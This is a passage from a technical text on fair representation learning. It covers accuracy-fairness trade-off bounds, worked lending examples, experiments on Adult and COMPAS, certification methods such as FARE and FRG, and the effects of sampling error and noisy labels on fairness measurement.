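If the owner tolerates some difference in acceptance rates, the bound falls by the same amount:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − demographic parity gap.

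With a gap of 0.10, for example, the lowest possible sum in the lending population is 0.20.

### Why conditioning on the outcome removes the bound

An encoding equal to the true outcome satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds, and a lender that follows it makes no errors. Its demographic parity gap of 0.30 equals the difference in base rates, so the lower bound on error is zero. Zhao and colleagues give this as their reason for aligning encodings conditionally on the outcome in CFair, their method that uses a separate adversary for each outcome.

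A lower bound of zero does not make the error small, since an encoding that is the same for everybody also satisfies both criteria. Zhao and colleagues therefore prove upper bounds too. Let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of people with Y = 1 whom the classifier refuses. If Z is aligned on both outcomes, FNR and FPR are the same in both groups, so

Err₀ + Err₁ = (p₀ + p₁) × FNR + (2 − p₀ − p₁) × FPR ≤ 2 × (FNR + FPR).

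The difference between the groups' error rates, or error gap, is then

|Err₀ − Err₁| = |p₀ − p₁| × |FPR − FNR|.

In the earlier encoding with values r, s and t, a lender that accepts only r has an FNR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups. Its error rates in the two groups are 0.22 and 0.16. As the formula predicts, the gap of 0.06 is the difference in base rates (0.3) times the difference between FNR and FPR (0.2).

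For classifiers that do not satisfy equalized odds exactly, the paper proves that

|Err₀ − Err₁| ≤ |p₀ − p₁| × (FNR + FPR) + 2 × equalized odds gap,

where the equalized odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The earlier limit on the demographic parity gap, the difference in base rates, also requires alignment on both outcomes.

An owner who aligns Z only among people with Y = 1 loses these guarantees. The r, s, t encoding satisfies equal opportunity exactly, yet a lender that accepts only s has a demographic parity gap of 0.35, above the base rate difference of 0.30. A lender that accepts r and s has a true positive rate of 0.9 in both groups but error rates of 0.18 and 0.59. For this lender, the first term of the bound on the error gap is 0.22, below the actual gap of 0.41. The second term is 1 because the false positive rates differ by 0.5, so the bound holds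 but gives no useful limit.

### When the data predict one group better

Conditioning on the outcome removes the loss of accuracy that comes from base rates, but a different loss remains. Suppose the lender's data reveal exactly who would repay in group 0. In group 1, the data give only a favourable or unfavourable signal, which is right for 80% of repayers and 80% of non-repayers. The encoder can also tell the groups apart.

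Of 1,000 people in group 1, 240 repayers and 140 non-repayers have the favourable signal, and 60 repayers and 560 non-repayers have the unfavourable one. With no fairness constraint, the lender makes the fewest errors by following the signal. It makes no errors in group 0 and 200 in group 1, so the two groups' error rates sum to 0.20.

Following the signal gives true positive rates of 1 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1. Equal opportunity requires the lender to close this gap. It could accept more people in group 1, but everyone not yet accepted there has the unfavourable signal, and each additional repayer would bring in more than nine non-repayers on average. Refusing some repayers in group 0 adds fewer errors, so the lender turns away 120 of the 600 repayers there, which lowers that group's true positive rate to 0.8. The error rates are then 0.12 in group 0 and 0.20 in group 1, for a sum of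 0.32.

For demographic parity, the lender starts with acceptance rates of 0.60 in group 0 and 0.38 in group 1. Refusing another person in group 0 who would repay adds one error. Accepting another person in group 1 with the unfavourable signal adds about 0.81 errors on average, because roughly one in ten such people would repay. The lender therefore accepts 220 more people in group 1, of whom about 21 would repay and 199 would not. This adds 177 errors to the original 200 and raises the sum of the two groups' error rates to 0.377.

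Equalized odds requires both error rates to match across groups. The lender cannot make its predictions for group 1 as accurate as those for group 0, so it has to make those for group 0 less accurate. Its best choice is to refuse 20% of repayers and accept 20% of non-repayers in both groups. Each group then has an error rate of 0.20, and the sum is 0.40.

| Constraint | Error rate, group 0 | Error rate, group 1 | Sum |
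|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| Equalized odds | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Under equal opportunity here, 120 creditworthy people in group 0 lose their loans, and no more people in group 1 get one. Under demographic parity, 220 more people in group 1 get a loan, but most of them would default.

If better data made the signal in group 1 right 90% of the time, the sum would be 0.10 with no constraint, 0.16 under equal opportunity and 0.336 under demographic parity. Equal opportunity would then add 0.06 to the sum instead of 0.12, and it would add nothing if the data were perfect. Demographic parity would add 0.236 instead of 0.177, because the lender would be giving up better predictions. This supports Hardt and colleagues' argument that equal opportunity rewards a lender for collecting better data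 on the group it predicts badly.

Sometimes, however, demographic parity reduces accuracy less than equal opportunity does. Suppose half of each group would repay and the signal in group 1 is right 80% of the time. Following the signal already gives both groups an acceptance rate of 0.5, so demographic parity requires no change and the sum stays at 0.20. Equal opportunity still requires the lender to refuse a fifth of the repayers in group 0, which raises the sum to 0.30.

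### Encodings for one prediction and for several

For a single yes-or-no prediction, requiring an encoding to satisfy the criterion for every classifier that uses it loses no more accuracy than constraining one classifier. The owner can find the most accurate fair prediction and release that as Z. This Z takes two values, and under equal opportunity each value occurs at the same rate among repayers in every group, so Z is aligned on Y = 1. The figures in the table therefore apply to both encodings and single classifiers.

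One encoding can serve lenders with different cut-offs without further loss of accuracy. Suppose the owner has a score for each applicant, with no ties, and sets Z to the share of repayers in the applicant's own group who have a lower score. Among repayers, Z is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. A lender using any cut-off on Z therefore has the same true positive rate in both groups, and it accepts the same people as it would with separate score thresholds for each group chosen to give that rate.

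The constraint reduces accuracy further when Z is also used to predict something else. Suppose a bank also wants to know who could repay a loan twice as large, and half of the repayers in group 0 could do so but only a tenth of those in group 1. If Z is aligned among repayers, any prediction made from it must be positive equally often for repayers in each group. Zhao and Gordon's proof then applies to repayers alone, so the two groups' error rates in predicting who could repay the larger loan sum to at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40. This limit would not apply if the bank built a separate, unconstrained classifier for loan size.

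### Costs on income and reoffending data

Zhao and Gordon measured the cost of demographic parity on the Adult data. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women are high earners, a base rate difference of 0.196. They trained a network with an adversary that guessed a person's sex from the encoding, and varied the adversary's weight:

| Weight on the adversary | Sum of error rates | Error gap | Demographic parity gap |
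|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

The errors rise as the parity gap falls. The theory predicts this rise, but the bound explains little of the errors' size. At the highest weight, it requires the errors to sum to at least 0.168, less than half of the measured 0.360. Even with no adversary, the network's errors summed to well above 0.196, because income cannot be predicted perfectly from the data.

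Most of the improvement in parity required little loss of accuracy. Raising the weight to 5 removed over 80% of the parity gap and added 0.020 to the sum. Raising it further to 50 added another 0.065 but removed almost none of the remaining gap. The higher weight may also protect against other classifiers, which this table does not measure, but an owner who looked only at the highest weight would greatly overestimate how much accuracy is lost in bringing this classifier near parity.

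Zhao and Gordon also prove that marginal alignment can bring the groups' error rates closer together. Their upper bound on the error gap is the sum of three quantities: the unpredictable part of the outcome in each group, the distance between the groups' distributions, and how much the best prediction rules for the two groups disagree. Alignment reduces only the distance. On the Adult data, alignment made little difference, and the error gap stayed between 0.106 and 0.116.

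Zhao and colleagues tested conditional alignment on the same data and on COMPAS, a data set about American criminal defendants. The COMPAS task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The groups are white defendants, 40% of whom reoffended, and black defendants, 53% of whom did. They compared CFair with Madras and colleagues' LAFTR and with Edwards and Storkey's adversary for demographic parity. They also included CFair-EO, which keeps CFair's two adversaries but trains the classifier with the ordinary prediction loss.

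On Adult, CFair, CFair-EO and LAFTR reached small equalized odds gaps and reduced the demographic parity gap. CFair-EO reduced the equalized odds gap more than LAFTR did. Edwards and Storkey's method reduced the demographic parity gap the most. Every method except CFair left an error gap of about 0.12. CFair brought it almost to zero at the highest fairness weight, but made substantially more errors.

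The increase came largely from CFair's prediction loss, which gives high and low earners equal total weight. Only about a quarter of the people in the data are high earners, so each one counts about three times as much as a low earner. The best classifier under this loss predicts a high income for anyone with more than a 25% chance of having one, and most of its high-income predictions just above that threshold are wrong. CFair equalized men's and women's error rates on Adult at least partly by making worse predictions about women. Women had the lower error rate to begin with, and the sum of the two rates rose while the gap between them closed, so women's error rate must have risen by at least six percentage points.

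COMPAS is more balanced, with 47% of defendants reoffending, and CFair did better there. Every method lost accuracy as its fairness weight increased, but CFair lost the least and had smaller gaps than CFair-EO. CFair's demographic parity gap stayed below the base rate difference, in line with the theorem. These experiments measure the accuracy lost under equalized odds, so they do not show how much accuracy CFair would keep with only the adversary for Y = 1.

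### The best attainable trade-offs

A published method's loss of accuracy may reflect poor training as well as the constraint. To separate the two, Dehdashtian and colleagues define two curves, each showing the highest possible accuracy at every level of unfairness. For the data-space trade-off, the encoder can use only the input X. For the label-space trade-off, the representation Z can depend directly on the true outcome and the group, so the curve shows what would be possible with perfect information. Better training can improve results that fall below the data-space curve. Reaching the area between the curves requires more or better data, and no method can get above the label-space curve.

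In the lending population, the label-space curve depends on the criterion. With groups of equal size, a predictor with perfect information can reach 100% accuracy under equal opportunity or equalized odds with a gap of zero. Under demographic parity, its maximum accuracy is 85% with a gap of zero, and this maximum rises by half a percentage point for each 0.01 of gap until it reaches 100% at a gap of 0.30.

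In the example with an imperfect signal in group 1, accuracy on the data-space curve is 90% with no constraint. With a gap of zero, it is 84% under equal opportunity and about 81% under demographic parity. As the owner tightens equal opportunity, the distance between the data-space and label-space curves grows from 10 points to 16. Under demographic parity, it shrinks from 10 points to about 4 because the label-space curve falls more than the data-space curve.

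Dehdashtian and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used their kernel method, U-FaTE, to estimate both curves for two tasks. One was predicting whether a celebrity in a photograph has high cheekbones, with four groups defined by sex and age. The other was predicting whether residents of Washington State have a job, with age as the sensitive attribute. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the label-space curve was almost flat at 100%. The data-space curve was about 20 points lower when the constraint was loose and about 40 points lower when it was strict. For demographic parity, the gap was also about 20 points when the constraint was loose, but it narrowed as the constraint tightened.

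They conclude that equal opportunity and equalized odds are more practical than demographic parity, because neither forces a model to give up accuracy. That reason holds only with perfect information. A distance of 40 points means that equal opportunity can greatly reduce accuracy with the data an owner actually has. Its advantage over demographic parity is that better data can remove the whole loss.

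They then compared the estimated curves with more than 1,000 pretrained image models, none of which had fairness training for these tasks. Over 900 were supervised models, which had been trained on labelled images, and they trained a simple classifier on each one's encodings. The other 100 or so were CLIP models, which classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions and need no further training.

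Among the supervised models, the more accurate ones tended to have smaller gaps in equal opportunity and equalized odds, both on the celebrity photographs and in a second task, predicting sex from photographs of people of seven races. This makes sense because a perfect classifier has no gap on either criterion, though it can still violate demographic parity. But even the most accurate models on the celebrity photographs had gaps of more than 11 points for equal opportunity and equalized odds, and more than 20 for demographic parity.

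The CLIP models showed the opposite relationship when predicting sex. The more accurate ones had larger gaps on all three criteria. A weak classifier can have small gaps because it predicts poorly for everyone, which may explain part of this result. Models trained on the CommonPool dataset tended to be fairer but less accurate than those trained on DataComp. On the cheekbones task, all the CLIP models were far below the data-space curve.

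A few supervised models beat the estimated data-space curve for predicting sex. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute this to the models' much larger training sets, which put them in the region that can be reached only with extra data. The estimate may also be too low, because U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the best possible encoder. An owner can use the curves as a guide to what is possible, but only the theoretical bounds are certain.

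### Meeting both criteria at once

Some owners may want equal acceptance rates as well as equal error rates. Bargh and colleagues' equation rules out demographic parity with equalized odds when base rates differ, unless the predictions are no better than chance. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend this result to approximate fairness. For a yes-or-no prediction, they show that in each group

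|TPR − FPR| ≤ (demographic parity gap + equalized odds gap) / |p₀ − p₁|.

The left-hand side measures how well the prediction separates people who would repay from those who would not. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a random one. If both gaps in the lending population are 0.05, it is at most 0.33.

The owner can reach this limit by discarding information at random. Suppose the encoder gives the true outcome for a random half of applicants and "refuse" for the rest. Equalized odds still holds exactly, with a true positive rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0. The demographic parity gap falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and the left-hand side falls from 1 to 0.5.

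Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of encoder on Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data: Edwards and Storkey's adversarial encoder, an encoder with an MMD penalty, and Zemel and colleagues' prototype encoder. Most of the resulting classifiers were well below the limit. All three encoders aim only at demographic parity, so an encoder trained on both criteria might come closer. Setting randomised thresholds separately for each group did reach the limit, but the lender would then need to know each applicant's group. Matsui Smola and Smola also found that exact equalized odds did not reduce accuracy for the harder-to-predict group in any of 30 tests. The same was true in the example with unequal information, where equalized odds raised only group 0's error rate.

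They conclude that encodings on which every model is fair carry no useful signal when base rates differ. This follows only if "fair" means both demographic parity and equalized odds. Demographic parity is compatible with equal opportunity, as Bargh and colleagues' mortgage example showed, because equal opportunity allows false positive rates to differ.

With perfect information, meeting both criteria adds no more error than meeting demographic parity alone. The earlier encoding with a common acceptance rate of 0.6 meets both, and its error rates sum to 0.30. In the example with unequal information, the best solution that meets both accepts 504 people in each group, with a true positive rate of 0.84. Its error rates sum to 0.396, compared with 0.377 for demographic parity alone and 0.40 for equalized odds.

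An encoding that satisfies both criteria has another drawback for lenders. Each value of Z is equally common in both groups overall and also equally common among repayers, so by Bayes' rule

P(Y = 1 | Z = z, A = a) = pₐ × P(Z = z | Y = 1) / P(Z = z).

Only pₐ depends on the group, so among applicants with the same encoding, those in group 0 are always twice as likely to repay as those in group 1. For any encoding, a group 1 applicant's chance of repaying is at most 50%. A lender that learns an applicant's group from another source has a strong financial reason to use that information.

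## Measuring the gap from limited data

An owner sees only a sample of the population, so measured gaps are estimates. Equal opportunity gaps are harder to estimate than demographic parity gaps because only people with Y = 1 count towards them, and the smaller group may have few such people. With an encoding, the owner also has to limit the gap of every possible classifier but can test only some of them.

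### Sampling error on the Adult data

Zhao and colleagues used a version of the Adult data with 15,060 people in the test set. Men make up 67.3% of it, and 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women are high earners. The demographic parity gap is therefore calculated from about 10,140 men and 4,920 women, but the equal opportunity gap is calculated from only the high earners, about 3,140 men and 560 women.

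If a classifier accepts a share q of both groups, the measured difference has a 95% margin of about

1.96 × √[q(1 − q)/n₀ + q(1 − q)/n₁],

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people compared in each group. At acceptance rates near one half, the margin is 0.017 for demographic parity and 0.045 for equal opportunity. Most of the second margin comes from the 560 women. Even an unlimited number of high-earning men would reduce it only to 0.042. To get it down to 0.017, the owner would need a test set seven times as large, with about 105,000 people.

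Some published differences are smaller than this. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's adversary produced true positive rates of 55.4% for women and 56.5% for men, in a test set with 590 high-earning women. The margin of error on that difference is 4.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be 5.4 points higher for men or 3.3 points higher for women. In Song and colleagues' comparison, the encodings trained for equal opportunity and for demographic parity had equal opportunity gaps of 0.022 and 0.027. With 560 high-earning women, that difference of 0.005 is about three women.

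Sampling error also makes small gaps look larger, because a gap is an absolute value and errors in either direction count as unfairness. At acceptance rates near one half, a classifier with no gap in the population would on average show an equal opportunity gap of 0.018 in this test set, compared with 0.007 for demographic parity. These figures assume the recorded outcomes are correct and leave out variation between training runs.

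### Noise in training batches

The same calculation gives much wider margins for the small batches that encoders train on:

| People sampled | High-earning women, on average | Equal opportunity margin | Demographic parity margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,060 | 557 | 0.045 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 512 | 19 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 128 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

The formula is rough for groups as small as five, but a batch of 128 clearly provides little information about equal opportunity. About 30% of batches of 32 contain no high-earning women, so the gap is undefined in those batches.

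Noise can also distort what the encoder learns. Suppose the training penalty is the gap measured in each batch of 128. A model with no true gap would still have an average penalty of about 0.20 for equal opportunity and 0.08 for demographic parity. It could lower that penalty by accepting nearly everyone or nearly no one, which reduces q(1 − q) without making the model fairer.

The balanced batches suggested earlier reduce the margin of error to 0.17 if each has 64 high-earning men and 64 high-earning women. However, the training set has only about 1,100 high-earning women, so these batches reuse the same women many times, and the encoder may be fair to those women but not to others. Beutel and colleagues found that an adversary could reduce gaps after training on only 500 people, but measuring a gap on 250 people from each group would still leave a margin of error of 0.09.

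### One classifier, a tested family and every classifier

Even with unlimited data, an owner could measure the wrong gap. The earlier encoding gave every repayer in group 0 the value 0.5, and gave half the repayers in group 1 the value 0 and the other half 1. A lender that accepts everybody has an equal opportunity gap of 0, and the largest gap among lenders that use a single cut-off is 0.5. But a lender that accepts only values between 0.25 and 0.75 accepts every repayer in group 0 and none in group 1, so its gap is 1.

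An equal opportunity guarantee has to cover the largest gap any classifier could produce, which is the total variation distance between the groups' encodings among people with Y = 1. Testing one classifier, or the best of a family, gives only a lower bound on that distance, and so does training an adversary, because it also belongs to a family of models. In this example, a logistic regression adversary would do no better than chance, however much data it had, because the average encoding is 0.5 in both groups.

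The total variation distance calculated directly from a sample is usually too large. A detailed encoding gives almost everyone in the sample a different value of Z. A classifier that memorises those values separates the groups perfectly, so the measured distance is 1 even if the groups have the same distribution. Testing the classifier on new people corrects this error, but the owner is then measuring the gap of a single classifier again, which can underestimate the distance.

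### Group information left after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how far an adversary's accuracy can understate what an encoding reveals. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary was trained to predict the author's race (inferred mainly from dialect), gender or age from the encoding. By the end of training, its accuracy was only about 50%, which is chance because the groups were equal in size.

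They then froze each encoder and trained a new network, which they call the attacker, to guess the group from the finished encodings. It had the same design as the adversary and used the same data. An attacker that is right a share a of the time, with groups of equal size, is itself a classifier with a demographic parity gap of 2a − 1, which gives the last column:

| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, encoder trained without adversary | Attacker's accuracy, encoder trained with adversary | Resulting gap |
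|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.17 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.15 |

With about 10,000 test tweets, the margin of error on each accuracy is only one point, so sampling error cannot explain these results. For sentiment and race, accuracy was even higher, at 59.7%, on tweets the encoder had not seen in training.

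Elazar and Goldberg found that attackers could predict the group better than chance even from the encoder's own training tweets, so the leakage was not limited to new tweets. Rare words seem to explain part of this. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, which the encoder had few chances to learn to disguise. Another likely reason is that the adversary has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing, while the attacker trains on a fixed one.

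Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. On sentiment and race, none of the larger adversaries beat the original one. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder could not learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg recommend testing with a separate attacker, preferably on new data, rather than trusting the adversary's own score.

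Their attackers predicted the group for people with either outcome. Each combination of group and outcome was equally common, so an overall gap of 0.26 means the gap is at least 0.26 for one of the outcomes, but not necessarily for Y = 1. To check an equal opportunity encoding, an owner should train and test the attacker only on people with Y = 1 and give both groups equal weight.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, tested eight methods on six data sets. They fitted about 110,000 models to look for group information in the encodings, using automated machine learning, which searches over many kinds of model and their settings. They conclude that encoders without randomness or rounding have serious problems removing this information, even when their encodings seem fair at first.

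They also give a theoretical reason. Some activation functions, such as the sigmoid, always give different outputs for different inputs. If no layer of a network gives two different people the same values, the encoding contains exactly as much information about the group as the raw data, both overall and among people with Y = 1. Training can then make the group harder to find, but it doesn't change the largest gap that any classifier could have.

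The theorem omits a necessary condition on the network's weights. For example, a network whose weights are all zero gives everybody the same encoding and so removes all the information. But ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights. An owner can avoid the problem by adding randomness, rounding the encoding, or using activation functions such as ReLU, which turns every negative input into 0.

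### A certificate from a finite set of encodings

A certificate is an upper limit, calculated from a sample, on the gap of every classifier that uses Z, and it holds with a stated level of confidence. *FARE* makes this possible by limiting the encoder to a small number of values. A decision tree sorts people into cells using simple tests on X, and everyone in a cell gets the same Z. The tree is built from tests that separate the outcomes but leave the groups mixed.

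With a finite number of cells, the largest gap of any classifier is

Σᵢ max[P(Z = zᵢ | A = 0), P(Z = zᵢ | A = 1)] − 1,

where the sum runs over the cells. For the earlier encoding with values r, s and t, this gives 0.46 + 0.55 + 0.34 − 1 = 0.35, the total variation distance found before. By Bayes' rule, the same quantity equals

When a representation Z takes finitely many values zᵢ and the sensitive attribute A is binary, the largest demographic parity gap that any binary classifier using only Z can have is Σᵢ P(Z = zᵢ) × max[P(A = 0 | Z = zᵢ) / P(A = 0), P(A = 1 | Z = zᵢ) / P(A = 1)] − 1.

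The certificate allows for sampling error in each part of this formula:

1. The owner uses the training data to calculate a lower limit on each group's share of the population. Reusing these data is safe because the shares do not depend on the encoder.
2. On validation data that the encoder has not seen, the owner calculates an upper limit on each group's share of every cell.
3. On the test data, the owner calculates an upper limit on the average over all cells, weighted by how common each cell is.

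The three steps have error probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, so the final limit holds with at least 95% confidence. It covers any model trained on Z because it is based on the worst possible decision in each cell.

In one example using medical records, with age as the group, a neural network had a demographic parity gap of 26.2% and the certificate was 39.1%. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on the same encoding, half to predict the outcome and half to predict the group. Some of those trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original network, but all 24 had gaps below the certificate.

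Using more cells improves accuracy but loosens the certificate, because each cell then contains fewer people. In one series of tests, the results were:

| Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 80.0% | 0.057 | 0.113 |
| 20 | 80.3% | 0.045 | 0.144 |
| 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |

For equal opportunity, the owner runs the same procedure only on people with Y = 1, and the tree mixes the groups only among those people. *FARE* reports fairly tight equal opportunity certificates on the medical records of more than 200,000 people, though the certificates were looser at higher accuracies.

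Smaller data sets can make the certificate almost useless. Suppose an owner uses the 30,162 people in Adult's training set for the first step and the 15,060 in its test set for the second. If the encoding has 20 equally common cells and perfectly matches the groups, the certificate would be about 0.2 for demographic parity but about 0.8 for equal opportunity, because each cell would contain only about 28 high-earning women. With five cells, the equal opportunity certificate would be about 0.35.

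### A certificate from a trained adversary

Luo and colleagues let the owner choose the largest acceptable gap, ε, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ. Their method, FRG, can use many kinds of encoder, including those with continuous encodings. It works as follows:

1. The owner splits the data into a large part for training and a smaller part for testing. The experiments used 90% and 10%.
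2. The owner trains one encoder on the large part, aiming for an encoding that is informative and likely to pass the test.
3. The owner trains a separate adversary on the same part to predict the group from the finished encodings.
4. The adversary guesses the group of each person in the test part. The owner calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the groups in how often it guesses group 1, usually with Student's t-test.
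5. If the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, the method returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The owner cannot keep trying new encoders on the same test data until one passes, because an unfair encoder would eventually pass by chance. The whole procedure is guaranteed to return an encoder with a gap above ε with probability at most δ. Returning no encoder counts as a success, so if δ is 10% and the method returns an encoder in only 20% of runs, up to half of the returned encoders could be unfair.

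Luo and colleagues tested FRG on the Adult data, medical records and Californian income data, with δ at 10%. They trained it and six other methods on 20 samples for each setting. FRG kept the demographic parity gap below ε in at least 90% of runs, and returned an encoder in at least 90%. LAFTR, CFair and the method from Song and colleagues often met the limit on validation data but exceeded it on test data, especially when a classifier tried to predict the group. The tree encoder from *FARE* also met the limits reliably, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε, and its predictions tended to be less accurate than FRG's.

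Twenty runs are a small sample for checking a 10% failure rate, because a method that fails 10% of the time would have no failures in 12% of such experiments. The classifiers used for checking were also ordinary trained models and may have missed larger gaps.

Strict limits can make the encoding useless. During training, FRG widens its predicted confidence interval by a chosen factor to avoid proposing encoders that will narrowly fail. On Adult, with ε at 0.035 and δ at 1%, factors up to 1.5 never produced an encoder that passed. Factors of 2.25 or more always produced one that passed, but classifiers trained on those encodings predicted income no better than chance.

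In an appendix, Luo and colleagues propose extending the procedure to equal opportunity by running it only on people with Y = 1, which requires their outcomes for the task. Their experiments certify only demographic parity. The sample size would be a serious obstacle for equal opportunity. In their Adult experiments, the test set had about 2,460 people, including about 820 women, of whom only about 90 were high earners. The method compares people in pairs, one from each group. If each woman appears in one pair and the adversary guesses each group about half the time, the interval extends about 0.04 either side of the estimate for demographic parity and 0.12 for equal opportunity. To reduce 0.12 to 0.04, the owner would need about 850 high-earning women, and finding that many would take nearly the whole training set.

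The guarantee also requires the best possible adversary. The confidence interval covers the sampling error in this adversary's gap, but not the chance that a better adversary would find a larger one. For example, a logistic regression adversary would pass the encoding with values 0, 0.5 and 1, even though another classifier has a gap of 1. Unequal group sizes add to the problem, as in Beutel and colleagues' experiments, because an adversary that maximises accuracy may always guess the larger group and show no gap.

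Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this assumption by limiting the mutual information between Z and A. On Adult, guaranteeing a gap below 0.2 required an upper bound on mutual information below 0.0044 nats. Encodings that met this limit had gaps close to zero and predicted income poorly, so the method was far stricter than necessary. An owner therefore has to choose between a restricted encoder whose certificate covers every classifier and a flexible encoder whose certificate depends on the adversary.

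### Continuous outcomes and conditional independence

With a yes-or-no outcome, an owner can at least test whether Z is independent of the group among people with Y = 1. For example, the owner can shuffle the group labels among those people many times and check whether an attacker predicts the real labels better than the shuffled ones. If Z is independent of the group among them, the shuffled data are just as likely as the real data, so the owner can control the false alarm rate. The test may still miss differences that the attacker is too weak to find.

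A continuous outcome, such as the exact share of a loan that a borrower repays, makes even this impossible in general. Equalized odds then requires Z to be independent of the group at every exact value of Y. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no useful test of this works for all distributions. A test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time whenever conditional independence holds also detects any given violation at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds for samples of any size, even when the group is binary.

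Almost no two people have exactly the same outcome, so the owner cannot compare groups at a single value of Y. Suppose the digits of Y after the tenth decimal place determined both a person's group A and their encoding Z. Z and A would then be independent given Y, because knowing Y exactly would fix both. Yet in a sample, they could look strongly related among people with nearly equal outcomes. Tiny differences in Y can carry information about A and Z in endless ways, and a test that avoids false alarms for all of them cannot detect real violations.

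In practice, researchers rule out such cases by assuming that Z and A change smoothly with Y. The simplest approach is to divide outcomes into ranges and compare the groups within each one. Wide ranges can show a gap where none exists, because people in the same range still have different outcomes, but narrow ranges contain few people. Some kernel tests similarly shuffle data only among people with close outcomes.

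Shah and Peters propose using regression instead. For a single coordinate of Z, the owner predicts Z from Y and separately predicts A from Y. For each person, the owner then multiplies the two prediction errors:

Rᵢ = (zᵢ − predicted zᵢ) × (aᵢ − predicted aᵢ).

If Z and A are independent given Y, these products average about zero. The test statistic is

T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R),

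where n is the number of people. Values beyond about ±1.96 suggest dependence at the 5% level. The test is valid for large samples if both regressions are accurate enough, and an owner can judge this more easily than a general assumption about the whole distribution. However, it looks only for a difference in averages, so it would miss the encoding with values 0, 0.5 and 1.

If the owner knows exactly how each group's share varies with the outcome, these approximations are unnecessary because valid tests exist. Otherwise, the owner can set a cut-off for the favourable outcome, as in training, which makes the test an ordinary comparison of two groups.

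## Whether the recorded outcome can be relied on

An owner who trains for equal opportunity uses recorded outcomes to decide whose encodings to compare, so errors in those outcomes can make the encoder align the wrong people. Let Ỹ be the recorded outcome and Y the true one. Training matches the groups' distributions of Z among people with Ỹ = 1, but the owner wants a guarantee for people with Y = 1.

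Demographic parity compares acceptance rates across whole groups, so errors in the recorded outcome Ỹ cannot create a gap in those rates. They can still lead to poor choices within each group, because the encoder learns from Ỹ which features are useful.

### Repayers whom the records miss

In the lending population, 300 of the 1,000 people in group 1 would repay. Suppose the records are correct for group 0 but wrongly list a random third of these 300 as defaulters, perhaps because a payment service popular in group 1 loses some transactions. The data then show 200 repayers and 800 defaulters in group 1.

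Let ν be the probability that the records miss a repayer in group 1. If ν is the same for all of them, whatever their features, then for any set S of encodings

P(Z ∈ S | Ỹ = 1, A = 1) = [(1 − ν) × P(Z ∈ S, Y = 1 | A = 1)] / [(1 − ν) × P(Y = 1 | A = 1)] = P(Z ∈ S | Y = 1, A = 1).

The factor 1 − ν cancels because the 200 recorded repayers are a random sample of the real 300, so an encoding aligned on recorded repayers is also aligned on real ones. The owner loses only sample size, which makes standard errors for group 1 about 22% larger.

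Equalized odds does not survive these errors. Group 1's 800 recorded defaulters include 100 repayers, so

recorded FPR₁ = 0.875 × FPR₁ + 0.125 × TPR₁.

An encoding equal to the true outcome violates the constraint, because its recorded false positive rate is 0.125 in group 1 and 0 in group 0. An encoding that satisfies the constraint can still have different real false positive rates in the two groups. For example, if the true positive rate is 0.9 and the recorded false positive rate is 0.2 in both groups, the real false positive rate is 0.2 in group 0 and 0.1 in group 1.

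The argument for equal opportunity fails if the errors depend on people's features. Suppose two thirds of the repayers in each group have a long credit history, and the records miss exactly the group 1 repayers with a short one. An encoding that reveals only the history's length is perfectly aligned among real repayers. Among recorded repayers, 67% of group 0 and 100% of group 1 have a long history. The owner would measure a gap of 0.33 and train the encoder to remove it, which would create a real gap or discard useful information.

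### Recovering the best classifier

A constraint that survives the errors can also correct for them. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, consider two groups in which the most accurate classifier accepts the same share of people and is wrong about the same share, η, at random. The disadvantaged group makes up a share r of the population, and the data mislabel a share ν of its positives. Among classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on these data, the one with the lowest recorded error is also the best for the true outcomes if

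(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

For example, suppose r is 25%, η is 10% and ν is 60%. Of the people in the disadvantaged group whom the best classifier would accept, 90% have Y = 1 but only 36% have Ỹ = 1. A model trained without a constraint would therefore refuse the whole group. Under equal opportunity, the model would then have to refuse everyone in the other group too, which would add far more errors than it removed. The left-hand side of the condition is 0.53, so the constrained model recovers the best classifier.

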